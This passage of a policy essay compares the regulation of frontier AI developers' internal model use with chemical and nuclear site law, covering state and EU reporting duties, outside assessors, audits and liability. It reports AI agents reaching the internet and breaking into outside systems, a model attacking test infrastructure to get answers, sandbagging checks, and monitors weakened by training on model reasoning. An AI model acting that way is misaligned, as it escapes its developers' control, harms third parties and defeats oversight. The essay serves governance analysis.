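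Large tests can't supply the missing evidence at the risk levels that matter. Buhl and colleagues' sketch sets the limit at one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer would need some 30 million years of operation without such an event to show by experience alone that it meets this limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest drawing carefully on expert judgement, revising the estimates as evidence arrives, and using methods that allow for linked failures. These steps would represent the uncertainty more honestly, but wouldn't necessarily make the estimates more accurate.

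An AI safety report is weaker without rates but still useful, because Annex II allows it to describe the conditions under which an accident could occur instead of giving the probability. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilities with firm requirements that don't depend on them. An authority could likewise require that certain agents have no internet connection, and check this by inspecting the equipment. Such rules work best for a model's surroundings, because nobody can yet give the same kind of guarantee about how the model itself will behave.

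### Paper safety

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's recent safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the Nimrod Review (2009) that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. He wanted to replace the term "safety case" with "risk case" so that they would look for danger rather than reassurance.

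The system safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that anyone who sets out to prove a system safe will tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. This is a serious objection to borrowing the safety report for AI, because an AI developer has strong commercial reasons to reach a comforting conclusion and thinner evidence than an aircraft maker. Touzet and colleagues add that AI safety cases often replace an untestable claim with a related one that can be tested. For example, "the model can't help an attacker" becomes "the model failed these tests", and a hurried reader may not notice the change. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, also thinks that safety cases encourage bad reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

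Feakins and colleagues reply that "paper safety" arises when the safety case is separate from the work of managing risk. On their account, a proper case gathers evidence from the start of development, which is close to what Greenblatt wants. They also point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Mylius answers that a team can start with the losses that matter most and turn each finding into a safety requirement, so that the analysis leads to action. Both replies describe good practice, and Haddon-Cave would probably have agreed with them, but they don't explain what would make a reluctant company follow it.

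Part of the answer is to change what the law requires. Leveson advises trying to show that the system is unsafe, and an authority could require the developer to pay a separate team to do that and to publish the team's strongest objections in the report. The authority could also require the developer to state, for each barrier, what observation would show that it had failed. At OpenAI, a statement that agents had no route to the internet would have become false on 26 May, and somebody would then have had to correct the report or stop the work.

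Mylius sees an advantage in structured methods because they break the analysis into small tasks that language models can help with, which would save scarce experts' time. But language models also make the paperwork problem worse, because a company can use them to produce a long, plausible report overnight. The length and polish of a report would then no longer show that anyone had thought about it. An authority could limit the report's length and question the engineers who run the agents about its scenarios without letting them consult the text.

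## Reports on internal use that AI laws already require

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to send it regular summaries of the dangers from their internal use of their models. New York and Illinois will require much the same from January 2027. The European Union's code of practice asks for some of this information when a model goes on the market. No AI law requires developers to submit safety reports like those refineries file.

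### Frameworks and summaries in California

SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts its main duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Each must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

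The definition covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it can apply to a finished model that is only stored, as Seveso applies to chlorine in a tank. Three of the framework's ten required subjects also concern models that may never be released. The developer must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering, and how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

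SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report on each new model, but only when they deploy it. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers do not have to publish this report for models they keep inside the company.

A large developer must separately send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. Developers can submit the summaries confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the public can't obtain the summaries through a records request.

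The phrase "any assessment" is the weak point because the act sets no minimum for what an assessment contains. Its depth depends on what the developer promised in its own framework, so a company with a thin framework can do a thin assessment and send a short summary. The act requires the office to review incident reports but not these summaries, and the summaries aren't among the reports it expressly allows the office to pass to other agencies.

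A developer counting in three-month periods from the day the law took effect would have owed its second summary at the start of July 2026, a few days before OpenAI's agents crashed the company's shared service. The public can't find out whether OpenAI told the state that agents had reached the internet in May. The office will publish yearly reports from January 2027, but the act only requires them to cover incidents.

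### New York and Illinois

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The summaries will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers.

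The differences mostly favour the regulator. A developer needs the New York office's agreement to send summaries on any schedule other than a quarterly one. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies and write rules that add reporting requirements. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, a phrase that California's law leaves out. Developers register in New York by filing a disclosure statement that names the company, its owners and its contacts.

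Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, became law on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duty to send summaries to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency appears to start then too, because the act sets no later date for it. The duty to publish a framework starts on 1 January 2028.

Illinois will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, the first such duty in an American state AI law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to all the material it reasonably needs. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the section of the act that covers the framework and the summaries, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report.

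The Illinois act's audit is the only part of the three laws that regularly gives an outsider access to the evidence, but the auditor checks only whether the company met the legal requirements and kept its own promises. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had fully followed a weak framework. Wilson Sonsini thinks the audit makes the Illinois act more vulnerable to a federal challenge than the other two laws, since the Trump administration prefers voluntary arrangements.

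In both states the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The larger penalty is at most 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for any company the main duties cover.

The internal-use duties do not apply to developers with too little revenue, however much they spend. Safe Superintelligence would be exempt until it had something to sell, unless it had an affiliate with high revenue. The duties also do not apply to developers whose models all took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A large developer with one model above that threshold is covered, but its summaries need not mention the models below it, such as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases.

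### The European model report

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to meet their duties under the AI Act, and providers that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

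For models with systemic risk, a signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. The first is a framework much like California's, due without redactions within five business days of its completion. The second is a model report, due before the model goes on the market. A serious incident or near miss can require the signatory to review its framework early. Seveso also has this provision, but the American laws do not.

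Under Measure 7.1, the signatory must describe in its model report how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A developer that had used a model for months to write its successor's training code would therefore have to tell the AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the remaining risks, and Measure 7.3 requires a description of all the security measures.

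The developer would have to report those months of internal use only at the end of them, though, because the report is due when the model reaches the market. Measure 7.1 would therefore give officials only a history of that use. If the model never reaches the market, the developer may never owe a report, depending on the unsettled question of whether the Act covers internal use.

### What a fuller report would contain

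Two papers from April 2026 try to fill in what the laws leave open. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, offers a single reporting template for California, New York and the EU. It assesses risk by whether a model, or an employee with access to it, has the means, motive and opportunity to do serious harm.

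| | A model acting by itself | An insider misusing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Scores on research, coding and hacking tests; share of the company's real engineering tasks it can do; ability to hide its reasoning | How much more it helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do; whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | Behaviour when it seems to be unwatched; cheating on tasks; a log of misbehaviour | Background checks; breaches of security rules; numbers of staff flagged |
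| Opportunity | Permissions; how much of its code enters live systems without human review; how often monitors catch known bad behaviour | Numbers of people with each kind of access, including to helpful-only versions; logging; approval by several people for sensitive steps |

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to fail first, because models keep improving. They want the company to present the strongest case against its report's conclusion, explain any missing evidence, and explain why serious misbehaviour in another developer's model would not recur in its own. This last requirement closely matches Seveso's rule on accidents with the same substances and processes. Companies would give regulators evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, because it could show a disloyal employee where the gaps are.

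The template has a better trigger than the laws. Under the template, a developer would report within 14 days if a new internal system, riskier than anything it had released, undermined its existing safety case. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. If the 14 days ran from the start of internal use, a report would have been due by 10 March, whereas a quarterly summary could have arrived as late as May. Even so, the template's deadline falls after internal use has begun.

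Its standard of safety is more doubtful. The developer only has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. This makes sense for weapons, because an insider gains little from a private model if a public one offers the same help. It makes much less sense for escape or sabotage by the model, which depend on what it can reach inside the company. The standard would also become easier to meet as public models became more dangerous, whereas a chlorine plant can't justify its tank by showing that another site has a larger one.

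The template also leaves out outside thieves unless they work with an insider, on the grounds that an internal model's weights are probably no easier to steal than a released model's. That may be true, but the stolen model may be far more capable if it is unreleased.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) covers any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, evaluation or producing training data, even if customers can use the same model. It starts from what the system is doing, while Delaney and colleagues, like Annex I, start from how dangerous the system is. Charnock and colleagues' approach is closer to OSHA's definition of a process and fits automated research better.

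They group their questions under four headings:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Usage:** which tasks they do, how long they run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** which safeguards exist, how the company has tried to defeat them, and how the models score on tests of misbehaviour.
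- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

The question about reviewed changes may be the most useful on either list, because the answer is one number that an inspector could check against the code records. The test scores will become outdated soonest. Charnock and colleagues warn that the tests they name may be close to saturation for the best models.

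They also take the companies' objections seriously. Figures on computing use could reveal a large training run long before release, and news that one developer had moved its chips to internal research might push its rivals to do the same. They propose publishing broad summaries and giving the details to regulators or to outside reviewers bound by confidentiality. They concede that this won't protect a company from a regulator that dislikes what it reads, though the purpose of reporting is to let regulators respond to what they learn.

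### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic has gone furthest in publishing reports of this kind, and Delaney and colleagues drew on them for their template. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considers whether its own models might sabotage the company's work. To test its monitoring, Anthropic trained some models to misbehave, either openly or deceptively, and checked whether the monitoring caught them. It also concedes that the security standard described in the report does not cover sophisticated insiders.

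In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that it had accidentally trained against the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of trouble, and that it was uncertain how far this had affected the finished model. Such training can teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning whatever it is doing, so the mistake weakened evidence that a safety argument might rely on. A reviewer would want to know about such a mistake, but SB 53 doesn't clearly require a company to publish it.

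The model's system card, a technical document released with its announcement, describes a 24-hour review before internal use. The review checked, among other things, whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. This resembles OSHA's pre-startup review, although a single day leaves little time to find a problem the model is hiding.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders find problems a company's own review misses. Anthropic voluntarily let David Rein, a METR employee, attack part of its internal monitoring and security systems. He spent three weeks on this and discovered several new vulnerabilities, as Charnock and colleagues report.

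### Compared with a Seveso safety report

The table sets the confidential summaries and the European model report beside the document an upper-tier chemical site must produce.

| | Seveso safety report | State summaries of internal-use risk | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Upper-tier quantity on site; due before operation starts | Revenue above $500 million and a model above 10^26 operations; due every three months by default | A model with systemic risk; due before it goes on the market |
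| Content | Management, surroundings, inventory, accident scenarios, emergency measures | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Past and expected use, reasons for accepting the risks, security measures |
| Recipient | Competent authority | Emergency agency in California and Illinois; financial regulator in New York | AI Office |
| Standard of proof | Operator shows it has taken all necessary measures | None, but no materially false or misleading statements | Developer justifies the risks as acceptable by criteria it has set |
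| Power to reject | Authority gives its conclusions and can prohibit operation | No express power; penalties for missing or non-compliant documents | Commission can demand information and access, or order a recall |
| Updating | Every five years, after a major accident, and before significant changes | With each summary | When the risks change materially |
| Public access | On request, with sensitive parts withheld | None | A summary where needed to reduce risk |

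The new laws improve on Seveso in one respect, because quarterly reporting suits a technology that changes monthly. But frequent reports are less useful when nobody has to respond to them, and a California official could file each summary without reading it and still comply with the act.

### A lower tier without an inventory

The state frameworks look more like the accident-prevention policy that even lower-tier Seveso operators must write than like a safety report. Both describe in general terms how a company manages danger, and the company must do what it has written. The New York and Illinois disclosure statements add something like a Seveso notification, but without an equivalent of its list of dangerous substances.

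The missing inventory is probably the most important gap, because without it an official can't tell whether a summary covers the company's most powerful model. The next most important gap is that SB 53 punishes false statements about risk but doesn't require the developer to show that the risk is low enough, so an honest summary of a badly run project would satisfy it.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment first published, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own precautions and government bodies verify what they claim. For internal use, California's rules so far mainly cover the companies' own precautions. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules in September 2026, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The independent testing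 that the governor proposed in November would add some verification if it became law.

New York could move sooner, because its office can already require further information that would help safety and transparency. It could plausibly ask by regulation for a list of internal models, the proportion of training-code changes that humans review, and a full report of the kind Delaney and colleagues suggest. That power covers only reporting and publication, so if a report were alarming, the office would need some other authority to stop the work.

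## Inspection, permission and the power to stop work

A regulator that receives an alarming report needs the power to check it and, if necessary, stop the work. Laws on hazardous sites vary widely in how strong they make these powers, and they vary most in what a company must do before it may start work.

OSHA's process safety standard is less demanding than Seveso III or nuclear law. The employer analyses the hazards, keeps the records on site and starts work after its own review. Under Seveso III, the operator of an upper-tier site sends the authority a safety report and gets an answer before work begins. Nuclear law is the strictest. Under Britain's Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a company may not run a reactor without a site licence, and the regulator can add safety conditions to the licence at any time.

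The difference matters most when a regulator has doubts it can't settle. An American chemical plant can start anyway, possibly before OSHA knows it exists. A Seveso site can start unless the authority finds grounds to prohibit it. A nuclear reactor can't start until the regulator is satisfied.

### The authority's answer and its power to prohibit

Article 10(6) of the European Union's directive requires the authority to examine the safety report of a new upper-tier site and send the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins. The operator therefore hears any objection while the design is still cheap to change.

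Under Article 19, the authority must prohibit the use of a site, or any part of it, if the operator's measures for preventing or limiting major accidents are "seriously deficient". In judging this, it must consider serious failures to act on earlier inspections. It may also prohibit use if the operator has missed the deadline for a notification, report or other required information. The operator can appeal.

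Requiring the authority to prohibit work in set circumstances would be valuable in AI, because an official who could choose would face heavy pressure not to halt a leading company's research. The power to prohibit work at only part of a site would also help. For example, an authority could bar AI agents from altering the main training code but leave the company's commercial service running.

The term "seriously deficient" is harder to apply to a monitoring system than to a corroded tank, since engineers broadly agree on how thick a tank's wall should be. An AI law would need to give examples of serious deficiencies, such as unmonitored agents with internet access or a shutdown procedure that failed its last drill.

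### Inspections and their timing

Article 20 requires each authority to run a programme of inspections covering a site's technical, organisational and managerial systems. Inspectors check whether the safety report matches what they find, and they don't have to wait for a report before they visit. They must visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has a programme based on a systematic appraisal of the hazards. That appraisal must consider at least the harm each site could do and its record of compliance. The authority must also carry out an extra inspection as soon as possible after a serious complaint, accident or near miss.

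The authority has four months after an inspection to send the operator its conclusions and a list of necessary actions. If it found an important breach, it must inspect again within six months.

These periods are too long for an AI developer. At the rate METR estimates, the time horizons of AI models would slightly more than double in the four months an authority has to write up one inspection. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using the model internally, so an inspector who visited on the first day of internal use might not have reported by the announcement. An authority could visit more often under its own programme, but the deadline for conclusions would need to be cut to days.

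The examination before start-up fits better. Large training runs can take three months or more, so if the report were due when training began, the authority would have about that long to read it. The authority would still lack test results for the finished model, but it could examine them when the developer reviewed the model before internal use.

### Public access and secrets

Article 14 requires some information about every Seveso site to be permanently available to the public, including online. People who could be affected by an accident at an upper-tier site must also receive clear instructions at least every five years, without having to ask. Anyone can request an upper-tier site's safety report and inventory of dangerous substances.

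Under Article 22, an operator can ask the authority to withhold parts of the report or inventory on grounds listed in a separate directive on environmental information, including public security and commercial confidentiality. If the authority agrees, the operator supplies an amended public version, which must still describe the major-accident hazards in general terms and their potential effects on people and the environment. Under Article 23, anyone whose request for information the authority refuses can seek a review.

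The authority always has the full report and decides what to withhold from the public. Under the arrangements AI developers have made with outside assessors, the company has much more control over what the public learns.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

None of the three American state laws on frontier AI gives a public official a routine right to inspect a developer. Most outside scrutiny comes from assessors whom the companies invite. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR was looking for signs that agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It needed the companies' approval to disclose non-public information.

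Anthropic went further in October 2026 by giving a team from METR "employee-like access", according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which compares this access to that of resident bank examiners. The six team members work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

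Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it shows the evidence to evaluators, who publish their reasoned conclusions. This resembles the Seveso arrangement, with METR in place of the authority, except that the company decides what to redact.

METR may say publicly that Anthropic has redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on it. In its November assessment of how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can therefore see where evidence was left out, though they still have to trust METR about what it contains.

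The access has already led to a public disagreement over Anthropic's August risk report, which considered the dangers of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR's team can be independent. But METR can only publish its view, while a Seveso inspector could order an operator to act.

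### Outside assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that his company would also give outside researchers employee-level access. Later that month OpenAI published seven principles for assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security flaw that an attacker could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about management.

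OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

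The agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, for which site regulation would matter most. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

| | Seveso inspector | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | Public authority | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
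| Access | Whatever the inspection needs | Similar to an employee's | Selected models and documents |
| Who can withhold findings from the public | The authority, subject to review | Anthropic, by narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Power to stop work | Yes, through the authority | No | No |

In a longer pilot, six Apollo Research staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own training or oversight, including during internal use, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, and has already used it. By 4 December it had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

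NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomes the choice of assessors but suspects that the company is retreating. OpenAI says the pilots meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pilots could meet those commitments and still fall short of Altman's promise, since the Accord appears to require less than he offered. A company can narrow a voluntary arrangement whenever it likes, and the assessor can only complain.

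### A profession of AI auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose turning such arrangements into a profession in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Private auditors would check developers' safety and security claims using non-public information, much as accountants check a company's books. The auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

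The proposal defines four levels of assurance. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a baseline for frontier AI generally. For the leading developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, with more access for auditors and less reliance on the company's word. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet guarantee that a developer isn't hiding a model, whereas a chemical inspector can measure what is in a tank.

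Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. That would suit companies whose models change weekly better than Seveso's five-year review does. The public would see a summary or redacted version, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report.

Companies would have a reason to look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. These safeguards are sensible, but they govern only the auditor, and somebody else would have to stop anything dangerous that a good auditor found.

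### What the EU's AI Office can do

The European Commission, through its AI Office, has the strongest legal powers over general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if necessary. It can order an evaluation when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate large-scale risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of scientific experts. Fines for providers can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, compared with a maximum of $3 million in New York.

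The AI Act doesn't provide for yearly inspections like Seveso's, so the AI Office mostly investigates once it has a reason to. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, but these measures do little about a model that has never left the company. It can also require measures to reduce a risk if the Commission's evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern. That power could in principle apply to work inside a developer, but only if the Act covers the model, which is uncertain for purely internal use.

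### The American position

American federal policy is formally against requiring developers to get permission before releasing AI models. Koonin (2026) traces how the policy developed in *Regulating AI Development*, a paper for the Hoover Institution. In January 2025, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI standards. A December 2025 order sought to override state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House urged Congress to set a single national standard. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators, but it expressly states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval before release. According to Koonin, the June order was a weaker version of a draft that the president withdrew because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

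The clause limits only what officials may do under that order, so Congress could still pass a licensing law. In practice, the government may already be deciding which models the public gets. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, states that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers face something like a licence without the safeguard of known criteria. A veto on releases also doesn't restrict internal use, and may keep a powerful model inside the company for longer.

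ARI's alternative would cover any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It would apply the same duties to internal and external use. Federal examiners would test the models and inspect safety practices, following the example of the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Developers would file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated AI research, and report material changes within four business days.

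Senior officials could also order an emergency halt to development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government asked, the halt would continue for a fixed period while the court considered the case. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension.

Compared with Article 19, this standard puts the burden on the government. In early July 2026, officials would have struggled to show imminent harm from OpenAI's agents, because OpenAI itself hadn't understood the danger. ARI partly solves this by requiring developers to write their own stopping conditions into their safety frameworks. It suggests that further development or deployment should wait while a safeguard's adequacy is in dispute. That rule probably matters more than the emergency power in ordinary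 cases.

### Do regulators know enough?

The most common objection to regulating AI developers this way is that the experts work for the companies. Under the Seveso Directive's recitals, member states should provide enough inspectors with the right skills, which is easier in an industry with many experienced engineers.

If each of the five to ten American firms at the frontier had a resident team the size of METR's at Anthropic, an authority would need 30 to 60 specialists, which may be manageable. ARI suggests using a national laboratory's special hiring and pay powers, and expects the government to run short of capacity for the volume of work before it runs short of competence. Private auditors could then share the routine checks, but the government would still do some examinations in every field so that it could judge the auditors' work.

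Even a well-staffed regulator would have difficulty judging the evidence. METR found that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that the company's own researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. A regulator can't be expected to settle questions that the developer can't, which is another reason to leave the burden of proof with the operator, as Seveso does.

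### Would disclosure leak secrets?

Companies fear that a government office holding several developers' secrets would be an excellent target for spies. The fear is reasonable.

Inspectors can reduce the risk of leaks by reading sensitive material at the company and taking away only their conclusions, as METR's staff do. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive items, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI summarise material too sensitive to share directly. They point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers.

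Unlike a chemical inspectorate, an authority that tests AI models takes on some of the hazard itself. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute reported in July that a model had tried to break into the institute's own test infrastructure to find the answers to an impossible task (Porcaro, 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*). A government laboratory that runs dangerous models should meet the same containment rules as a developer.

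### Would licensing protect the largest firms?

Licensing can reduce competition as well as danger, because large companies can more easily afford the paperwork. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, note that most of the cost of approving medicines comes from the experiments a firm must run beforehand, not from the decision. They also suspect that approval may work only in an industry with few firms. If they are right, a regulator would have some reason to accept having few firms.

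High thresholds address much of this objection. ARI's $100 million threshold would exclude nearly every start-up, and a safety report would cost little compared with what any developer that met the threshold spends on training. Notification also protects newcomers better than licensing, because they can begin unless the authority finds something seriously wrong.

Under ARI's method of setting standards, the regulator can raise the minimum for everyone when one developer shows that a stronger precaution is feasible, and the minimum never falls below the level of protection already reached. A rich company could therefore adopt an expensive measure partly to burden its rivals. HSE's caution about standards that only a few employers meet would guard against this. An AI regulator could require leading firms' precautions only where they demonstrably reduce risk.

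Koonin makes almost the opposite objection, that the most important companies might escape supervision altogether. Bank examiners have power because banks need charters, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer that disliked its supervisor could move abroad or publish its models. He still supports requiring developers in the United States to keep detailed safety records open to a government body, as long as nobody claims that this controls AI worldwide.

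Moving would be costly for a company with thousands of staff and enormous data centres, though not impossible. Publishing the weights is the more worrying threat, because it would let a developer respond to an inspector by giving everyone a copy of the model, and a chemical operator has no equivalent option. An AI site law would need to treat publishing a listed model as a major change that the developer must report in advance and the authority could prohibit.

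### Licensing on the nuclear model

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states. A smaller, newer group covers the safety of civil nuclear power and other high-risk industries, and is the most relevant to a law that regulates AI developers as major-hazard sites.

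Several of these works favour a single outside regulator with deep technical knowledge and powers over the whole life of a system, including development and testing. Some would have private auditors check governance and security under public supervision, while officials test the most dangerous models themselves. One proposal borrows "affirmative safety" from nuclear regulation, requiring developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance.

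Hatz also describes how AI differs from the nuclear field. AI is software, it changes very fast, it is mostly in private hands, and experts disagree about its risks. She argues that the comparison is still useful because we can learn from why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The obstacle to applying affirmative safety to AI is the lack of data on how often AI safeguards fail.

Carpenter and Ezell give a more exact test of whether licensing would work. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto over what the firm does next. In medicine, it depends on the regulator being able to identify the product and the firms, on reliable tests for the main harms, and on development and testing being hard to hide.

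Frontier AI meets the condition about firms, partly because there are few leading developers. It falls well short of the condition about the product, because a model changes constantly and its risks depend on the tools and permissions it is given. Tests for the main harms are immature, and a company can train and test a model without outsiders noticing. Licensing the site and its operator, as nuclear law does, would avoid having to define the product but would not solve the other problems.

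One advantage of approval over a reporting law is that it gives a company a reason to test for dangerous abilities, because the company can't get permission to proceed without results. Carpenter and Ezell add that firms with a steady stream of new products have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, and AI developers release models far more often than drug companies release medicines. Approval can also be required at an earlier stage than sale, as in the United States, where companies need official clearance before they can begin studying a drug in people.

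Requiring every frontier developer to hold a full nuclear-style licence seems premature while nobody can say what evidence would qualify a developer for one. It would be easier to defend requiring permission only for a few steps that are hard to undo, such as giving a new class of model the ability to alter its successor's training. For everything else, developers could notify the authority and go ahead unless it prohibited the activity.

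### Strict liability

Lawmakers could also make developers pay for any harm they cause instead of requiring permission. In most American accident cases, the victim has to show negligence, meaning the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Courts apply strict liability to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite. The defendant then generally pays for the harm regardless of its precautions. Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, argues that strict liability should cover advanced AI, since the companies themselves describe their safeguards as imperfect.

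His main example is the series of break-ins by OpenAI's models, of which he had counted at least four by late July. Under strict liability, judges would not have to decide what counts as reasonable care in a fast-changing field. The company that hosts a model and the user who runs it could each be liable for the full harm. Because liability here is a matter of state law, state legislatures could act without waiting for Congress.

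The rule needs no inspectors, requires firms to disclose few secrets in advance and leaves small firms free to start. It also rewards precautions that no regulator has thought of. Its weak point, as Porcaro acknowledges, is that courts have traditionally applied it to physical injury and property damage rather than stolen data or financial loss. He thinks courts could extend it, especially where a cyberattack causes physical harm, but a legislature would probably have to settle the matter.

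Liability has two other limits that matter for site regulation. A victim has to know whom to sue, and if OpenAI had kept no logs, Hugging Face might never have found out. Liability also works poorly for the worst accidents, because a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that adds little to its caution.

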